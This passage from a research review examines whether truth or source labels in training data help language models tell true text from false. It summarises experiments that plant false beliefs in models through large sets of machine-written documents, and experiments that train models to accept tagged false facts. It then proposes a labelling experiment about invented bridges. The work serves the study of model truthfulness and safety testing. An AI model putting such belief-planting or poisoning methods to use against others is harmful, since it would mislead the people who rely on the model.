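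How the effect works is also unclear. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to read the tags as something like "this statement is true" and "this statement is false", although they don't think this would have let anyone predict the results. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) similarly suggests that the model infers how reliable each source is from how well its statements fit the rest of the data. A more mechanical explanation is that, after the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag also shifts the answers to related questions in the right direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some support for this when they compared the updates that definitions and their questions would cause.

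The main limitation is that the data was artificial. Each definition was a few words long and each tag covered exactly one claim, so the model never had to work out which part of a passage the tag applied to.

### Warnings on false documents

Results are less encouraging for longer text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how to make a model believe something false, which is useful for some safety tests. For each false fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on the mix. They did this for 24 false facts, ranging from the plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league in 2022, to the egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

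A model can repeat a claim without relying on it for anything else, so the researchers measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- *Generality:* Does the model use the fact in other tasks? One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and the model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- *Robustness:* Does the model stick to the fact under pressure? The researchers told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text, or had another model argue with it over four turns.
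- *Internal representation:* Does a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classify the fact as true?

Training on the documents often produced beliefs that passed all three tests, although beliefs in egregious facts were more fragile. Telling the model the same things in its prompt changed its answers, but it gave up those beliefs when pressed.

In the experiment closest to truth labels, reported in an appendix, the researchers put a warning at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. They also tried a longer version that identified the false parts, and another that labelled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". The warnings reduced belief in the egregious false claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. When the researchers asked models directly whether the documents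 were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the warning and identified the documents as false.

Each warning in effect labeled a whole document "false" in plain English. The longer version came close to claim labels because it identified the false parts, but it listed them all at the top instead of marking each one where it appeared.

The researchers trained the model on conversations in which the instructions presented a set of facts as false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed these instructions, the model no longer believed the facts. The same approach in ordinary documents reduced belief substantially but didn't prevent it. Slocum and colleagues think the model learned the false facts as part of a role. If so, a label works better when it changes the model's task than when it only comments on the text.

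Belief was also about the same whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none at all. This is a mild reason for concern about LawZero's contextualization, which needs a model to make good use of information about sources.

Random tags had an effect and clear warnings had almost none. The most likely reason is that the other training text made the random tags useful, since answers there agreed with definitions that had one tag and contradicted those with the other. The 40,000 documents with warnings all agreed with each other, and nothing else in the data contradicted them. The experiments also differed in sensitivity. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for a small difference over 20 runs, and an effect of that size could be hard to see when a model already accepts a false fact nearly every time.

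Models don't handle a source's stated reliability well, even when it is in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a prediction from a source whose accuracy the prompt declared. Both shifted towards the prediction even when the declared accuracy was 0%, and both shifted more at 1% than at 5%.

### Teaching a tag's meaning with many facts

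If a model has to learn what a label means from examples, the next question is how many it needs. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any fact that appeared inside a particular tag. Each training example began with a fact in the tag, followed by a document that treated it as true. They masked the tag during training, so the model learned to predict only the document. They then put new facts in the tag and asked the model about them. They counted an answer as belief only if it agreed with the fact and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning mentioned the tag as the source.

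On simple questions, an 8-billion-parameter model believed 9% of new false facts before training, 65% after training on 100 different facts, and 86% after 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably helped. On claims from two public datasets, belief rose from about 16% after 100 training facts to about 60% after 4,000.

Extra documents about the same facts helped much less. With 40 training facts and a mix of harder questions, belief rose from 21% with one document per fact to 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. A project with a limited budget should therefore probably label many different claims rather than many texts about the same ones.

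The researchers also included documents with true facts in the tag, because otherwise the model could have learned that the tag meant false text would follow. They added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, so that the model would behave normally in those cases. Without the additional examples, the training affected the model's answers much more, even when there was no tag. This suggests applying both "true" and "false" labels to text on the same subjects and in the same styles. If every "false" label were on a page about miracle cures, the model might learn only to recognise that subject.

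A larger, 27-billion-parameter model followed the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without mentioning the tag in no more than 20% of cases. It seems to have mostly learned to obey the tag. To see whether the smaller model was silently doing the same, Sutradhar and Roger looked in its internal activity for traces of words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model showed many of these traces when it read a false fact, but the trained model showed about as few for false facts as for true ones.

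These results all concern a tag in the prompt. The experiment shows that a tag's meaning can carry over to claims the model has never seen. It does not show that a model will discount a false claim it has learned from labelled text.

### Source and quality tags in pretraining

Researchers have also put tags on ordinary pretraining text, usually to make training faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) placed each document's web address before its text. One of the paper's hypotheses is that the model learns to give more weight to documents from useful sources, which would be implicit meta-learning on a large scale. Another is that the addresses help the model organise the data without it learning which sources are useful.

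Some tags had no noticeable effect. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but tags that gave a quality score or a topic didn't speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores and topics could help, but coarse ones again made no difference. A truth label with four or five possible values is very coarse. These experiments show that a model won't necessarily use a sensible label, but they measured general ability and not truthfulness, so a truth label could still be useful without speeding up training.

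Labels can also do some harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages with hidden properties. Models trained with tags were worse at working out those properties from a short prompt alone than models trained without tags. Similarly, a model that always had truth labels in training might get worse at judging text that has none. This is another reason to leave part of the data unlabelled.

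### Separating true from false without labels

Models already separate true from false text to some extent without any truth labels. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to similarities among reliable sources. Encyclopedias and good newspapers tend to share a style and agree with each other, so a model can learn to recognise a "truthful persona" and continue text in the same way.

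One test used questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe could predict with moderate success whether the model would answer truthfully, using only the model's internal activity while it read the question. The researchers then trained the model on truthful answers to some of the questions. On other questions about unrelated facts, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to people. Training on general quiz questions didn't produce this improvement, so practice at answering questions can't explain it. However, "no" is often the right answer in this dataset, so the model may partly have learned to say "no" more often. On a second set of misconceptions, the gain was only five percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

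A smaller experiment shows when this fails. Several imaginary authors wrote equations with made-up operators, each with a true and a false meaning. When some authors were truthful about nearly everything, a model trained on their equations predicted that another truthful author would be right about an operator they had never used. When each author was right about different operators, the model learned no general pattern of truthfulness. It even gave false answers about an operator for the most truthful author, because the most similar author was wrong about it.

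Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), removed style altogether. Each of their training sequences contained two statements, which were either both correct or both random. A model that can tell whether the first statement is true will predict the second one better. If a share ρ of the sequences is true, and there are very many possible wrong answers, this reduces the loss on the second answer by

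H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The gain is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, small models eventually learned the distinction. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and after about 7,500 their internal activity began to separate true sequences from false ones. When every sequence was true, the fully trained models never learned to do this. That is a modest argument for labelling false text instead of deleting all of it.

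A real model showed a similar pattern. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assigned the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones.

The theory requires false statements to occur near each other, and the evidence for this in real text is weak. Ravfogel and colleagues used the news articles in MAVEN-Fact, in which annotators marked 2.1% of events as certainly false. When one event in an article had this mark, another event in the same article also had it about 4.3% of the time, twice the rate expected if the marks were independent. But annotators marked events according to what the article said, whether or not it was right, so an accurate denial such as "The bridge did not collapse" counts too. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, but they are weak evidence that errors do.

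Unlabelled training also has trouble with errors that follow a pattern. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was

P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

so a model that merely copied the frequencies in the data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When the same false rule produced all the errors of a given type, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. (They fell slightly short of 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were shorter.) One other false rule did lose out to the truth, for reasons that remain unclear, so consistency alone may not decide the matter. Still, popular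 misconceptions are consistent errors, and labels probably have most to add there.

### What this implies for paragraph labels

If a model already tracks what kind of source it is reading, a label on a whole paragraph could work better than the label's accuracy on individual claims would suggest. The model would only have to learn to connect the word "true" with a distinction it already makes. This might not take many labels. Joshi and colleagues found that training on a fifth of their questions worked as well as training on four-fifths.

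The model may learn to associate the label with the style of careful sources rather than with accuracy. It would then be good at identifying conspiracy sites as unreliable, which a capable model can probably do already, but no better at detecting a wrong length in a well-written guidebook. Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial sequences contained no mixed passages, so their results can't show what a model would learn from such passages.

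Moderate clustering of false claims wouldn't make paragraph labels accurate either. Suppose 5% of claims are false and one false claim doubles the chance that a nearby claim is false. If we know that one claim in a ten-claim paragraph is false, each of the other nine has a 10% chance of being false. On average, about eight of those nine are true, and labeling the paragraph "false" would mislabel them.

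### A test of documents, sentences and claims

A dataset builder could compare the units directly by labelling the same facts in different ways. The following design borrows the two stages from Krasheninnikov and colleagues:

1. *Write the text.* A program invents 2,000 bridges and ten facts about each. For every bridge it writes two documents, and each document states all ten facts in five sentences like "The Arden bridge opened in 1932 and is 400 metres long". Each document gets two facts wrong that the other gets right. Every bridge then has four disputed facts, and the correct and incorrect versions are equally common.
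2. *Label it.* The builder makes five copies of the text with no labels, document labels, sentence labels, claim labels, and claim labels in random order. A control token goes before each unit, and a unit is "false" if any part of it is false.
3. *Teach the labels.* The model trains on the documents about 1,400 of the bridges, along with questions and correct answers about them.
4. *Add new facts.* The model trains on the documents about the other 600 bridges, without any questions.
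5. *Ask held-out questions.* The builder asks about the 2,400 disputed facts in the second group.

The builder should also repeat the test with clustered errors, so that one document about each bridge contains all four errors and the other contains none. If the model used the labels perfectly, and guessed between the two versions when the labels didn't help, it would score as follows:

| Labels | Scattered errors | Clustered errors |
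|---|---|---|
| None, or random order | 50% | 50% |
| Document | 50% | 100% |
| Sentence | 89% | 100% |
| Claim | 100% | 100% |

When errors are scattered across documents, every document contains a mistake and is labeled "false", so the labels don't help the model. With sentence labels, the correct version of a disputed fact shares its sentence with one of nine other claims, two of which are false. So in two cases out of nine, both versions are labeled "false" and the model has to guess which is correct.

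Real models will fall well short of these ceilings, and the comparison measures how far. Claim labels could do worse than sentence labels in practice, for example if the extra tokens in the middle of sentences make the text harder to learn from. If correctly placed claim labels do no better than the same labels shuffled at random, the model is not using them. The builder can also mix scattered and clustered errors in the proportion found in a sample of the real dataset.

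Some questions should be indirect, following Slocum and colleagues. For example, "Would a 350-metre cable reach across the Arden bridge?" tests whether the model can use the length as well as recite it. The builder should ask each question once with the "true" token in front and once without it. The version with the token tests Trott's proposal, and the version without it tests whether the labels changed what the model relies on by default. In the fourth step, the builder could also leave some documents unlabelled and give others an unfamiliar token, to see whether the strange result with the new tag appears again.

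With 2,400 questions, the margin of error for one run is about two percentage points, or somewhat more because questions about the same bridge aren't independent. Tags had a small effect in the earlier experiments, so the builder should run each version several times, on a model with at least a billion parameters. One run by Krasheninnikov and colleagues took about six hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, five runs of all ten versions would take about 300 hours, and probably much longer because the documents are longer than the definitions used in that run.

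Nobody has misconceptions about invented bridges, so a second test could use real misconceptions, such as the belief that camels store water in their humps. The builder would label text about half of them, then test the model on all of them. If the model improves on both halves, it has learned something general about truth. If it improves only on the labeled half, the builder will have to find and label text about every misconception that needs correcting.
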